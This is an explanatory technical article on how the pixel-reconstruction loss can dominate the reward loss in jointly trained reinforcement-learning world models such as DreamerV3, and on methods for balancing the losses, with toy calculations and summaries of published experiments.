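# Loss domination in joint world-model training, and the methods for balancing losses

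## The losses of a world model and how one comes to dominate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow a given action. The agent can then practise on predicted experience. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an early version, the Dyna algorithm of 1990, which trained its policy (the rule for choosing actions) on a mixture of real and simulated steps. The main attraction is sample efficiency, meaning how well an agent performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. Real trials on a robot are slow and wear out the hardware, whereas simulated trials use only computing time.

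A world model that works from camera images has to predict both images, which contain thousands of values, and the reward, which is a single number. Designers usually train one network on both by adding the prediction errors, called losses, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the sum. Each adjustment is based on the gradient, which gives how fast the sum changes as each parameter changes. If one loss is hundreds of times larger than the other, it can dominate, meaning that it supplies so much of the gradient on the parameters both predictions use that the other loss has little effect on them.

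### The parts of a Dreamer-type model

Much of the research on this problem uses the Dreamer family of agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. It handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a training curriculum.

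At each time step, an encoder compresses the current image into a latent state, a vector from which the model makes all its predictions. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, before the next image arrives. A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and a reward head predicts the reward from it. In DreamerV3, the latent state has a recurrent part, which carries memory from step to step, and a random part, which the encoder samples after it receives the image. The decoder and the reward head take both parts as input.

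The agent learns its behaviour inside this model. The transition model rolls forward about 15 steps from a latent state that came from real experience. The reward head scores each step, a critic network estimates the rewards still to come, and an actor network learns to favour actions that score well. The decoder has the largest loss, but the agent does not use it in this process or when choosing an action. Its purpose is to force information into the latent state during training.

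The actor and critic cannot restore information missing from the latent state. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) reports that their losses on imagined trajectories do not directly update the world model, because they use copies of the latent state that block gradients. (DreamerV3 does add a value-prediction loss on stored real experience, with a weight of 0.3.) If the latent state omits the position of a small object, the actor cannot react to that object, and the reward head will misjudge any reward that depends on it.

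### The joint objective and the shared parameters

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, write the training objective of such a model as a weighted sum:

L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

The observation loss L_o is the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true image, given the latent state. The reward loss L_r is the same quantity for the true reward. If the outputs are Gaussian with fixed variance, both losses are squared errors, up to constants. The dynamics loss L_d is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the latent state the encoder infers from the new image with the one the transition model predicted from the past. Reducing it moves the predictions towards the encodings and makes the encodings more predictable.

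The multipliers w_o, w_r and w_d are the loss weights. Ma and colleagues report that Dreamer-type models typically set all three to about 1. *NashDreamer* (2026), a variant for two-player games with hidden information, still uses DreamerV3's constants and deliberately leaves them untuned in every game except Leduc, a small form of poker.

How far each loss reaches depends on the wiring:

| Part | What it computes | Losses that train it |
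|---|---|---|
| Encoder | latent state from the current image and memory | L_o, L_r, L_d |
| Transition model | next latent state from the previous one and the action | L_o, L_r, L_d |
| Decoder | image from the latent state | L_o |
| Reward head | reward from the latent state | L_r |

The encoder and the transition model hold the shared parameters. In DreamerV3, the recurrent part of the transition model receives gradients from all the losses, while a small output layer that predicts the random part of the latent state receives them only from L_d. One loss can dominate another only in parameters that both losses train. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that a parameter serving a single task depends only on that task's gradient, so differences in scale between tasks are not a problem for it. The reward head, for example, always trains on rewards, but what it can learn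 depends on whether the encoder has kept the information it needs.

Some recent models avoid the joint sum in their main training phase. According to Murphy, Dreamer 4 first trains a video model on 2,500 hours of Minecraft play with action labels but no rewards, then trains a policy inside that model. Balancing L_o against L_r matters for models trained on both losses together, such as DreamerV3 and most of its relatives.

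### Why the losses differ in size

Ma and colleagues feed most of their models 64 × 64 pixel images with three colour channels, so each image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. L_o sums one error term per value, whereas L_r has one term.

As a running example, suppose pixel values span a range of 1 and the squared error averages 0.002 per value. The reconstruction is then fairly good, with a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. Summed over 12,288 values, the squared error gives L_o ≈ 25. If the reward loss is L_r = 0.1, the ratio is about 250 to 1, even though the reward prediction, with a typical error of 0.32, may be much worse for the agent's purposes than the reconstruction. Real gaps are of similar size. Ma and colleagues measured one of about 100 to 1 on robot tasks.

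The ratio depends a good deal on convention. If a programmer averages the pixel errors instead of summing them, L_o becomes 0.002 and the reward loss is 50 times larger than L_o, though the model and the task haven't changed. Averaging is equivalent to setting w_o = 1/12,288. Resolution also rescales L_o. At 128 by 128 pixels, the size that Ma and colleagues used for Minecraft, the same error per value gives L_o ≈ 98 and a ratio near 1,000 to 1.

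Summing the loss over pixels also gives larger areas of the image more weight. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) observe in *StarWM* that the reconstruction gradient scales with the area something covers, regardless of its relevance to the dynamics. If an object three pixels wide and three high differs from its surroundings by 0.2 in each channel, erasing it from the reconstruction adds 27 × 0.04 ≈ 1.1 to L_o. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.01 adds 12,288 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.2. The two mistakes add nearly the same amount to the loss, even if the robot has to pick up that object.

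### Loss size, gradient size and gradient direction

Parameters respond to the gradients of the losses. A loss whose curve lies far above another's may therefore control the training, but the curves alone do not establish that it does.

A constant term can make a loss much larger without affecting training. The full negative log-probability under a Gaussian of unit variance includes a term of ½ log 2π, about 0.92, for every value, which adds up to roughly 11,300 over 12,288 values. A program that keeps this term reports an observation loss above 11,000 where one that drops it reports 25, but the training runs are the same because the term contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient depends only on how the loss changes as the parameters move. The balancing method in *SLAW* (2021) uses the fact that, for smooth losses, the length of the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation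 of the loss over a small neighbourhood of the current parameters, whatever the loss's average level there.

A loss can also be large because its target is random. Suppose the camera adds independent noise with variance 0.002 to every pixel value. No latent state of moderate size can store 12,288 random numbers, so L_o stays near 25 even after the model has learned everything about the scene. The observation loss has reached its noise floor, the part of a loss that no model can remove. Its gradient still fluctuates from batch to batch but averages to zero. Rewards can have a noise floor too. If the environment adds noise of variance 0.1 to each reward, the best possible value of L_r is 0.1.

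Noise in images is a more complicated case, because the encoder receives the image that the decoder must reproduce. It can pass random details to the decoder if they are simple enough to fit into the latent state. Zhang and colleagues built a test environment in which a shape jumps to a random place at every step. They found that DreamerV3's latent state records the shape's current position almost perfectly, although it contains no information about the next one. In such a case, the observation loss falls well below the minimum one would expect if the model had to predict the image in advance. The randomness raises the dynamics loss instead, because the transition model cannot predict the latent state.

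Even away from any floor, the ratio of two losses is a poor estimate of the ratio of their gradients. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it scales with the square root of the loss. In the running example, the image error, taken as a vector of 12,288 differences, has length 5 and the reward error has length 0.32, a ratio of 16 compared with 250 for the losses. Backpropagation through the decoder and the reward head then rescales each error according to how sensitive the output is to the latent state. A very sensitive decoder could raise the ratio to 250 or more, while pixel errors that call for opposite changes in the latent state cancel and lower it. If the two sensitivities were equal and nothing cancelled, setting w_r = 250 would equalize the weighted losses but make the reward gradient 16 times as large as the observation gradient. Balancing a world model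 therefore requires choosing which quantity to equalize, such as the losses or their gradients.

Direction is a separate matter from length. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, use one measure for each. For direction they take the cosine similarity of two gradients g and g′, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed; a negative value is a gradient conflict. For length they take

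2‖g‖‖g′‖ / (‖g‖² + ‖g′‖²)

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and about 0.12 for lengths in the ratio 16 to 1.

The relative length of two gradients and the cosine between them can vary independently. An observation gradient 16 times as long as the reward gradient does little harm if both point the same way, because each step that improves the image also improves the reward prediction. If the gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −1, neither loss dominates, but any small step that reduces one increases the other.

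Elich and colleagues measured both quantities in networks that label street scenes, indoor scenes and faces. They compared the gradients of different tasks on the same image with the gradients of a single task on different images. Gradients conflicted in direction about as often between images as between tasks, but their lengths consistently differed more between tasks. They concluded that differences in length are the main difficulty that multi-task training adds. None of their networks was a world model, and a reward is a far smaller target than a depth map, so we can only presume that the result holds for world models. Ma and colleagues also do not regard gradient conflict as the main problem in world models.

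### What the optimizer cancels

Ma and colleagues train their world models with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size of each parameter automatically. Adam keeps a running mean m of the parameter's gradient and a running mean v of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by

γ m / (√v + ε)

where γ is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Multiply the whole objective by 10, and m and √v both grow tenfold. The step stays the same. Loss weights of (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) therefore train almost identically.

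Adam does not prevent domination on shared parameters. Elich and colleagues showed that for a parameter that receives only one loss, such as those in the reward head, a constant weight cancels exactly as above (ignoring ε). On a shared parameter the gradient is w_o g_o + w_r g_r + w_d g_d, and Adam cancels only a factor common to all the weights, so the ratio between the terms remains. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, no weight cancels on any parameter, and each weight acts as a separate learning rate for its own loss.

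Raising w_r from 1 to 100 under Adam thus changes the latent state that the reward head receives, but does not directly speed up the head's learning.

Adam can make domination more complete. Suppose a shared parameter receives a steady gradient of 16 from the observation loss and −1 from the reward loss. The sum is 15, so m = 15, √v = 15, and the step has size γ. Without the reward loss, m and √v are both 16, and the step is the same. The reward loss makes no difference until w_r exceeds 16, when the parameter reverses direction. Real gradients fluctuate, so the threshold is less sharp in practice. Noise in the observation gradient also enlarges v, which shortens every step on the shared parameters. An observation loss at its noise floor can therefore slow reward learning even though its average gradient is zero.

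### A toy case with two factors

A toy example shows how the loss weights can determine what the latent state contains. Two independent numbers, a and b, replace the image. Both have mean zero, but a has variance 100 and b has variance 1. For instance, a could represent the changing light in a room and b the position of the object that the robot must grasp. The reward equals b. The encoder, decoder and reward head are linear, the latent state has one dimension, and there is no dynamics loss.

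The latent state can carry one factor in full, and the decoder can do no better than guess the average of the other. The expected losses are:

| Latent state holds | L_o | L_r | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the large factor | 1 | 1 | w_o + w_r |
| b, the reward factor | 100 | 0 | 100 w_o |

Keeping b gives the lower total only if 100 w_o < w_o + w_r, that is, if w_r > 99 w_o. With equal weights, the model discards b, the only quantity that matters for reward, so its reward predictions are no better than a constant guess.

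Mixing the factors does not lower the loss further. If a share p of the latent state's variance comes from a, the total loss is w_o(100 − 99p) + w_r p. This is linear in p, so the minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1, unless w_r is exactly 99 w_o, in which case every mixture does equally well. The best factor to encode therefore switches abruptly as w_r passes 99 w_o. A designer who tried w_r = 10 and then w_r = 50 would see no effect and might reasonably conclude that the weight was unimportant. The transition would be gradual if the reward depended on both factors.

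*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) solves the general linear problem, in which a latent state of any dimension K is used for both a supervised prediction and a weighted reconstruction. As the reconstruction weight goes to zero, the solution becomes ordinary least squares on the supervised target. As the weight goes to infinity, the solution becomes principal component analysis, which keeps the K directions in which the data vary most. The weight affects the solution unless the top K directions for reconstruction are also the top K for the target.

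They then tested how close real images come to meeting that condition. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification largely agreed, even when the latent dimension was only a fifth of the input's. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all reduced the agreement. On the TinyImagenet photographs, a classifier reached 45% accuracy when given only the high-variance directions that account for 90% of pixel variance, and 55% when given low-variance directions that account for about 20%. These experiments tested object categories rather than rewards, but the objects that determine a reward in a robot task are often small and set against a varied background, which is the unfavourable case for reconstruction.

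If the toy model has a second latent dimension, both factors fit, both losses can reach zero, and the best solution no longer depends on the weights. Domination then affects only the speed of learning. Under plain gradient descent from small starting values, the part of the network that carries a grows at a rate proportional to 100 w_o, and the part that carries b grows at a rate proportional to √(w_o² + w_r²). With equal weights, the network learns b about 70 times more slowly than a. With w_r = 100 w_o, the two rates are nearly equal. Balestriero and LeCun saw the same order in deep autoencoders trained on photographs, which learned high-variance directions first and the directions most useful for recognition last.

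Practical world models fall somewhere between these two cases. Their latent states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a detailed video scene can use much of that capacity, and the dynamics loss penalizes any information that the transition model cannot predict. According to Murphy, a model with limited capacity usually uses it on background pixels at the expense of small moving objects, because the background reduces the squared error more. Even when capacity is plentiful, slow learning is harmful in reinforcement learning, because the agent gathers its own training data and a poor policy may rarely reach the situations in which rewards occur.

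### Explicit and implicit models

Removing the observation loss is one way to stop it from dominating. Ma and colleagues classify world models by whether they include this loss. Explicit models, such as Dreamer, learn to predict both observations and rewards, with the aim of duplicating the whole environment. Implicit models learn only task-relevant quantities: rewards, values (the total reward expected from a state) or policies. They are based on the principle of value equivalence, which holds that a model is good enough if the rewards it predicts along a trajectory match those of the real environment, however poorly it predicts what the agent would see. The best-known example is MuZero, which plans moves in board games and Atari games with a model trained on rewards, values and policies.

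An implicit model has w_o = 0 in the joint objective, so in the toy case it keeps b at any positive w_r. However, it has to learn its latent state from one reward per step instead of 12,288 pixel values, and in many tasks that reward is almost always zero. Murphy notes that predicting values or policies may also give too little feedback when rewards are sparse, so designers commonly add a loss that trains the model to predict its own next latent state.

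TD-MPC, a family of agents for continuous control, is built this way. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) compares TD-MPC's objective with Dreamer's. Both include reward prediction, but Dreamer also reconstructs pixels, while TD-MPC predicts values and trains its predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation. That encoding comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient that passes the value forward but blocks the gradient from flowing back. Without a safeguard like this, the encoder could make the latent prediction perfect by mapping every observation to the same vector.

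Other designs keep most of Dreamer but drop the decoder. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces pixel reconstruction with the prediction of a continuous internal representation, and NE-Dreamer, one of the models compared in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, predicts the encoder's next output. These models are harder to classify because they predict features of the whole observation without producing an image. They no longer sum 12,288 pixel errors, but they still combine a loss on a feature vector with a loss on a single reward, and their designers still have to choose the weights.

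## What happens when reconstruction dominates

In the two-factor toy case, equal loss weights left the reward factor out of the latent state. Ma and colleagues looked for a similar failure in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, by changing one number in its training objective and comparing how fast the agents learned.

### One weight, three robot tasks

The experiments used three tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of 50 simulated jobs for a robot arm. The arm pulls a lever up in Lever Pull, pulls a handle sideways in Handle Pull Side, and hammers a screw on a wall in Hammer. Each run lasted 250,000 steps, or 500 attempts of 500 steps each. The loss gap of about 100 to 1 comes from these tasks. Agents were trained with w_r at 1, 10 and 100, while w_o stayed at 1.

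The larger reward weights considerably improved sample efficiency. Lever Pull did best with w_r = 100 and Handle Pull Side with w_r = 10, and Ma and colleagues also used 10 as the balanced weight for Hammer. Their Finding 1 is that the coefficient of the reward loss greatly affects how efficiently a model-based agent learns. Earlier researchers had set reward weights of 100 or 1,000 by hand, but in models without a decoder and mostly for scenes with noisy backgrounds, unlike Meta-world's visually simple scenes.

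Two of the three tasks did better with a weight of 10 than with 100, even though 100 roughly cancels the 100-to-1 gap between the losses. This suggests that equal losses are not the ideal, which fits the earlier calculation, where the gap between the gradients was much smaller than the gap between the losses. The three weights tested were a factor of ten apart, so they locate the optimum only roughly.

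Raising w_r weakens the dynamics loss as well as the observation loss, because Adam cancels any factor common to all the weights. Weights of (1, 100, 1) therefore train almost like (0.01, 1, 0.01). The weaker dynamics loss probably does not explain the gain, because in a later ablation Ma and colleagues beat DreamerV2 by a clear margin with automatically adjusted weights, whether they held w_d at 1 or adjusted it too.

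DreamerV3 narrows the gap between the reward and observation losses by replacing the squared reward error with a larger classification loss over reward bins. But on RLBench, another robot-arm benchmark, Ma and colleagues still found the reward loss two orders of magnitude smaller than the observation loss.

### The Lever Pull test

An agent that learns faster also collects better data, so improvements in the online runs could come from a better world model or from better data. Ma and colleagues therefore trained one DreamerV2 agent on Lever Pull and saved all 250,000 steps of its experience, which range from poor attempts to good ones. They then trained new agents on this fixed buffer, varying only w_r.

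To see what the models had learned, they picked a trajectory in which the default agent, with w_r = 1, fails to lift the lever. Each model received the first 15 frames and then predicted the next 35 from the actions alone. In the default model's predicted images the lever rises with the arm. In the simulator it stayed where it was. The model trained with w_r = 100 correctly left the lever down. On their conference poster, Ma and colleagues give the rewards at every fifth frame:

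| | Frames the model received | Frames it had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.788, 0.551, 0.228 | 0.117, 0.094, 0.075, 0.070, 0.063, 0.064, 0.068 |
| Predicted, w_r = 1 | 0.697, 0.571, 0.293 | 0.241, 1.033, 1.907, 2.125, 6.602, 7.711, 8.609 |
| Predicted, w_r = 100 | 0.850, 0.567, 0.275 | 0.120, 0.141, 0.057, 0.051, 0.032, 0.035, 0.018 |

While images are coming in, the two models predict the reward about equally well. Once the images stop, the default model's prediction climbs to more than 120 times the true value. Over the seven predicted frames in the table, its rewards add up to 28.2, compared with 0.55 for the true rewards and 0.45 for the model with w_r = 100. The error appears early enough to affect the actor, which trains on imagined trajectories of about 15 steps. By the third predicted frame, 10 to 15 steps after the last image, the default model predicts 1.907 where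 the true reward is 0.075.

The default model predicts an image of a raised lever and assigns it a high reward. Because the reward matches the image, the reward head seems to be working correctly, and the error seems to arise earlier, in the prediction of the latent state. Ma and colleagues describe this error as a spurious correlation between the robot's actions and the lever's movement. Their Finding 2 is that a dominant observation loss can lead a world model to learn such correlations without correcting its wrong reward predictions. In their slides, they call the results hallucinations.

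This single trajectory was chosen because the default agent failed on it, so we can't infer from it how often such errors occur. The fixed buffer may also make the errors worse than in normal training, where an agent with access to the simulator would try the false pull, get almost no reward, and add that failure to its training data.

### How well the latent state records object positions

A second test on the same kind of offline-trained agents covers many trajectories and all three tasks. If a large reward weight makes the latent state more useful, the positions of task-relevant objects should be easier to predict from it. Ma and colleagues collected 10,000 segments of 50 steps from the evaluation episodes of the default agent and another 10,000 from those of an agent with a balanced reward weight (100 for Lever Pull, 10 for the other two tasks). They pooled the segments so that neither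 model had the advantage of being tested only on its own behaviour. They then trained a small four-layer network on 90% of the segments to predict the objects' true positions from the latent state, and measured its squared error on the remaining 10%.

The balanced weight gave lower errors, which is better evidence than the Lever Pull example that the models generally differ in what they represent. It does not prove that the default latent state lacks the positions altogether, since a small network can also fail to extract information that is present but hard to decode. The distinction may not matter much for the agent, because the reward head and the actor are also small networks and face the same difficulty.

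*ALPS* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a visual encoder built for world models. The encoder is trained on several objectives, including image reconstruction and captioning. In short training runs, removing reconstruction lowered the error of a probe for the scene's state by 8.5%, and removing captioning lowered it by 4.3%, which suggests that the objectives compete for the encoder's capacity. The effect is modest, and the full recipe keeps reconstruction because pixel decoding was more than 70% less accurate without it. These experiments did not involve a reward, but their results are consistent with Ma and colleagues' view that learning to reproduce pixels can make a model somewhat less accurate about the state of the scene.

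### From a few pixels to a false reward

A small object covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to a pixel loss. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) notes that models trained with such a loss typically produce coarse reconstructions that get the large, static and easy regions right.

Static regions may take up little of the latent state. If the wall behind the robot never changes, the decoder can store it in its own parameters and reproduce it in every image. But when something changes across a large part of the image, such as the arm, a moving background or the lighting, the decoder needs new information about it at every step and can get it only from the latent state. Small objects compete with these large changes for the latent state's capacity and for the encoder's training signal.

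The effect depends on how the missing detail relates to what the latent state contains. Suppose the latent state records the motion of the arm but not whether the gripper has caught the lever. Suppose also that 80% of the pulls in the buffer succeed and earn a reward of 8, while the rest earn nothing. The latent state then lacks the information needed to separate successful pulls from failed ones, so the reward head minimizes its squared error by predicting the average reward, 6.4, for every pull.

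This mistake adds little to the total loss. The mean squared error on the pulls is 0.8 × 1.6² + 0.2 × 6.4² ≈ 10.2, so if one frame in 100 shows a pull, the mistake adds about 0.1 to the average reward loss. In the running example, where L_o ≈ 25, the model could lower the total by the same amount by reducing its pixel loss by 0.4%. With w_r = 100, the same mistake adds about 10 to the total, equal to 40% of L_o, and its gradient on the encoder and transition model is also 100 times larger.

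The actor then trains on the false rewards. Since a careful pull and a careless one both earn 6.4 in imagination, nothing in its training favours the careful one. In the real environment, some of the careless pulls fail, and the failures enter the buffer. If the success rate there drops to 50%, the reward head's prediction drops to 4, which is less exaggerated but still the same for both kinds of pull. New data helps the agent to grip the lever properly only once the latent state encodes the difference between them. Until then, the agent learns little from its real attempts, so its sample efficiency is poor.

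Reconstructions can look good even when this happens. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026), a study of where world models mispredict the total reward in games, cites earlier work in which visual fidelity diverged from task success.

### Where the damage is large and where it is slight

Ma and colleagues expect domination to do the most harm in scenes where the reward depends on small objects, as in robot manipulation and some Atari games, and in scenes where large parts of the image vary for reasons unrelated to the task. Minecraft has both features. Among their Meta-world tasks, the default weights did worst on Push and Assembly. DreamerV2 learned no useful policy on these tasks in a million steps, while a version with balanced losses succeeded in most attempts.

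To test the effect of irrelevant variation, they used DMC Remastered, a modified form of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to run or balance. The environment randomly resets the floor texture, background, body colour, target colour, reflectance, camera position and lighting at the start of each episode. On its Cheetah Run task, DreamerV2's dynamics loss diverged during training but converged when they balanced the losses. They argue that a stronger reward loss lets the model bypass the distractors and learn transitions that matter to the task, which are easier to predict.

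That explanation is plausible, but the dynamics loss can rise for other reasons. The encoder may simply be putting more into the latent state, or the reward may have too much weight. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, on the standard suite's Quadruped Run task, an excessively large reward coefficient also made the dynamics loss diverge. On Cheetah Run, the agent's returns improved along with the loss, which is stronger evidence for reconstruction domination than the loss curve alone.

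Ma and colleagues balanced the losses on four tasks from the ordinary DeepMind Control Suite, where the background is plain and the body prominent, and saw a noticeable gain only in Quadruped Run, one of the harder tasks. They point out that agents had already nearly saturated the easier tasks, and they suspect that the remaining limits come from how the agent learns behaviour. These results are therefore a weak test of how reconstruction affects the latent state.

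Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with clear images and distinct objects, also showed only a marginal gain. Reconstruction may be useful in this game. *Dreamer-CDP* notes that earlier agents without reconstruction did worse on Crafter than agents with it. The gradient-stopping ablation of DreamerV3 also suggests that the model depends heavily on its reconstruction loss.

Other groups have found the same divide between clean and cluttered scenes by removing the decoder instead of changing a weight. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) trains the latent state to share as much information as possible with local features of future observations. In small-scale experiments, this method matched Dreamer in the default setting and substantially outperformed it with distractors or natural video backgrounds. *TaskSense* (2026) likewise describes reconstruction as highly effective on standard visual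 control benchmarks, but notes that it preserves information whether or not that information is relevant for control. The attention-based model in *StarWM* also clearly outperformed reconstruction-based agents under visual distraction, but the paper warns that objectives without reconstruction can lose key information about the environment. The model's attention uses an 8 × 8 grid, which can be too coarse for tiny objects.

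### Independent evidence on small features

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of object size. It introduces DMC-Subtle, a benchmark of five DeepMind Control tasks in which the important objects are shrunk to a few pixels. The target in the Reacher task is a third of its original size, and the ball that the agent must swing into a cup is a twelfth. If those figures refer to width, the target's area falls to a ninth and the ball's to 1/144. The reconstruction penalty for leaving out an object falls with its area, but the reward depends on the object as much as before.

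R2-Dreamer keeps DreamerV3's architecture but removes the decoder. It replaces the reconstruction loss with one that makes the latent state match the encoder's image features and discourages different components from carrying the same information. On 20 standard control tasks it was competitive with DreamerV3, and on DMC-Subtle it did substantially better. Maps of the image regions that influenced the policy were sharply focused on the Reacher target for R2-Dreamer and more diffuse for the other agents.

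The pixel loss cannot be the whole explanation, because R2-Dreamer also beat agents that have no decoder. Several of those agents rely on random shifts of the training images, and when Morihira and colleagues added such shifts to R2-Dreamer, its performance on DMC-Subtle dropped significantly. This suggests that random shifts can also cause an agent to lose track of small objects.

R2-Dreamer's results on Meta-world are harder to reconcile with those of Ma and colleagues, who found that reweighting the losses helped DreamerV2 a great deal on that benchmark. Across all 50 tasks, R2-Dreamer was only competitive with DreamerV3, so removing the pixel loss brought no clear advantage. Both results can be right, because R2-Dreamer leaves the reward loss at its usual weight, and its feature loss may dominate the reward loss instead. An average over 50 tasks can also hide large effects in a few.

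*EDELINE* (2025) offers a closer parallel to the Lever Pull case, in a different kind of model. It generates future Atari frames by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and predicts rewards from a memory state that the image generator also uses. Training included the loss-balancing method of Ma and colleagues, and an ablation removed it. In BankHeist, the model without balancing failed to track the player's small character in its predicted frames, and the agent scored 139.8 instead of 854.0. In RoadRunner, the predictions lost visual details relevant to the reward, and the agent scored 23,272.5 instead of 32,020.0.

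Those two games had the most striking failures. Across all 26 games, balancing raised the average score in 18, left one unchanged and lowered it in seven, but each average comes from only three runs. Ma and colleagues had written that small objects make balancing particularly useful in Breakout, Qbert and Gopher. In EDELINE, balancing helped in Qbert, made almost no difference in Breakout and lowered the Gopher score from 7,982.7 to 6,102.3. Small objects therefore do not reliably predict which games will benefit, at least not across architectures.

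Adding a loss can also help small features, without removing or reweighting anything. *Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same concern, that pixel reconstruction may favour irrelevant features over small but important ones. It adds a loss for predicting future embeddings to DreamerV3 and reports significant improvements on Atari and on a control suite with visual distractions. These improvements are consistent with that concern, although an extra prediction loss might help for other reasons.

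Video models trained without any reward provide less direct evidence. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests whether VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing masked parts of a video, still represents a ball internally after the ball goes out of sight. For a ball 32 pixels across in a frame 224 pixels wide (about 1.6% of the image), the larger version of the model scored 1.00 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first two time slices, then 0.13 and zero. For a 16-pixel ball it scored 0.40, 0.13 and zero, and for smaller balls it scored zero from the start.

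Those figures show a clear effect of size, but its cause is less clear. V-JEPA 2, which predicts features instead of pixels, also lost the ball almost at once in its released form, but retained it far longer with masks that cover only part of the clip's duration. The masking method, as well as the choice between pixels and features, therefore affects how long a model retains an object. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of intuitive physics, found that the video model Cosmos stopped reconstructing a ball properly after a few frames even though the ball was still visible. The ball's small size is one possible reason, though the study calls this speculative, and the test also used a much reduced frame rate and footage unlike the model's training data.

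## What happens when reward prediction dominates

If a dominant observation loss keeps the lever's position out of the latent state, raising w_r can bring it back, as it did in the Meta-world experiments. In the two-factor toy case, it would also work to raise w_r until the reward loss alone determines what the latent state contains. But that calculation assumes two things real agents rarely have: unlimited data, because it uses expected losses, and an informative reward at every step.

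### How little information a reward carries

Minecraft is an extreme case. In the version that Hafner and colleagues used, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. Every other reward is zero, apart from adjustments of 0.01 when the player loses or regains health. Ignoring those adjustments, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of at most 12/36,000, or about 0.0003, over a full-length episode, so learning to distinguish a cave from a forest can barely reduce its error. Over the same episode, the decoder has to match about 442 million pixel values.

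Frequent rewards still give the encoder limited guidance. Suppose the reward head is linear and predicts r̂ = u · z from the latent state z, where u is a vector of learned parameters. The gradient of the squared error with respect to z is

2(r̂ − r)u

The true reward r affects only the sign and length of this gradient, which always lies along u, no matter which object the encoder failed to represent. With a linear decoder, the direction of the reconstruction gradient depends on which pixels are wrong, so gradients from different images can span all the dimensions of the latent state. A nonlinear reward head can use different directions in different states, but the reward still provides only a single number.

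Another problem is that states with equal rewards can have different futures. For example, a robot at a locked door may or may not have the key. The reward is zero in both cases, so the loss for predicting the current reward doesn't penalize an encoder that maps both to the same latent state. The dynamics loss doesn't prevent this either, because a latent state that contains less information is easier to predict.

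*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the condition, from bisimulation theory, under which states can be merged safely. For every action, the merged states must yield the same reward and lead to the same next latent states with the same probabilities. The two states at the door fail the requirement on next states, because trying the door has a different result in each. A loss on the current reward tests only the reward requirement.

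### Predicting rewards several steps ahead

One remedy is to train the model to predict the rewards that follow a whole sequence of actions. The model starts from a state in a stored trajectory and replays the stored actions internally, and the loss sums the squared errors of its reward predictions until the trajectory ends. Researchers often call this the MuZero loss, although MuZero also has other losses. The loss separates the two states at the door, provided the data include attempts to open the door and collect what lies behind it.

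Jiang shows that this proviso can be very demanding. A version of his counterexample with three steps and two actions, L and R, is small enough to write out. In the real environment there is only one state at each step, so earlier actions have no effect. The only reward comes at the end: 1 if the last action is L, and 0 if it is R. A wrong model keeps a record of all the actions and makes one false prediction:

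| Action sequence | True final reward | Wrong model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four ending in L | 1 | 1 |
| LLR, LRR or RLR | 0 | 0 |
| RRR | 0 | 100 |

Only the sequence RRR reveals the error. An agent that acts at random produces it in one trajectory out of eight, but with H steps the probability of choosing R every time is 1/2^H. At 20 steps this is below one in a million, and a data set of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing the sequence. If the data set doesn't contain it, the reward loss is zero for both models. A planner that uses the wrong model will then choose R every time, because the model predicts a reward of 100 when the actual reward is zero.

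The same data are ample when measured by what Jiang calls state-action coverage. The random policy takes R half the time at every step, so it visits each state-action pair on the all-R path at least half as often as the all-R policy does. The reward loss needs trajectory coverage, which compares the probabilities of entire action sequences, and here their ratio is 2^H. Predicting the next state by maximum likelihood needs only state-action coverage. In the example, the wrong model predicts that R and L lead to different states, and the first recorded R that is followed by another state contradicts it.

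Pixel reconstruction does not fully share this advantage. Jiang points out that a small squared error on the next observation guarantees accurate returns only under further assumptions, for example that similar observations have similar values. Small objects violate that assumption because images that differ in only a few pixels can have very different values.

Randomness in the environment causes a different failure. Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to state A, where action L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. The true model samples A or C independently of what happened in the data, so under random actions its expected squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts an invented state B, where both actions give a reward of 1/2, has an expected squared error of 1/4. Minimizing the reward loss therefore favors the wrong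 model, under which the best policy has an expected reward of 1/2 instead of 1.

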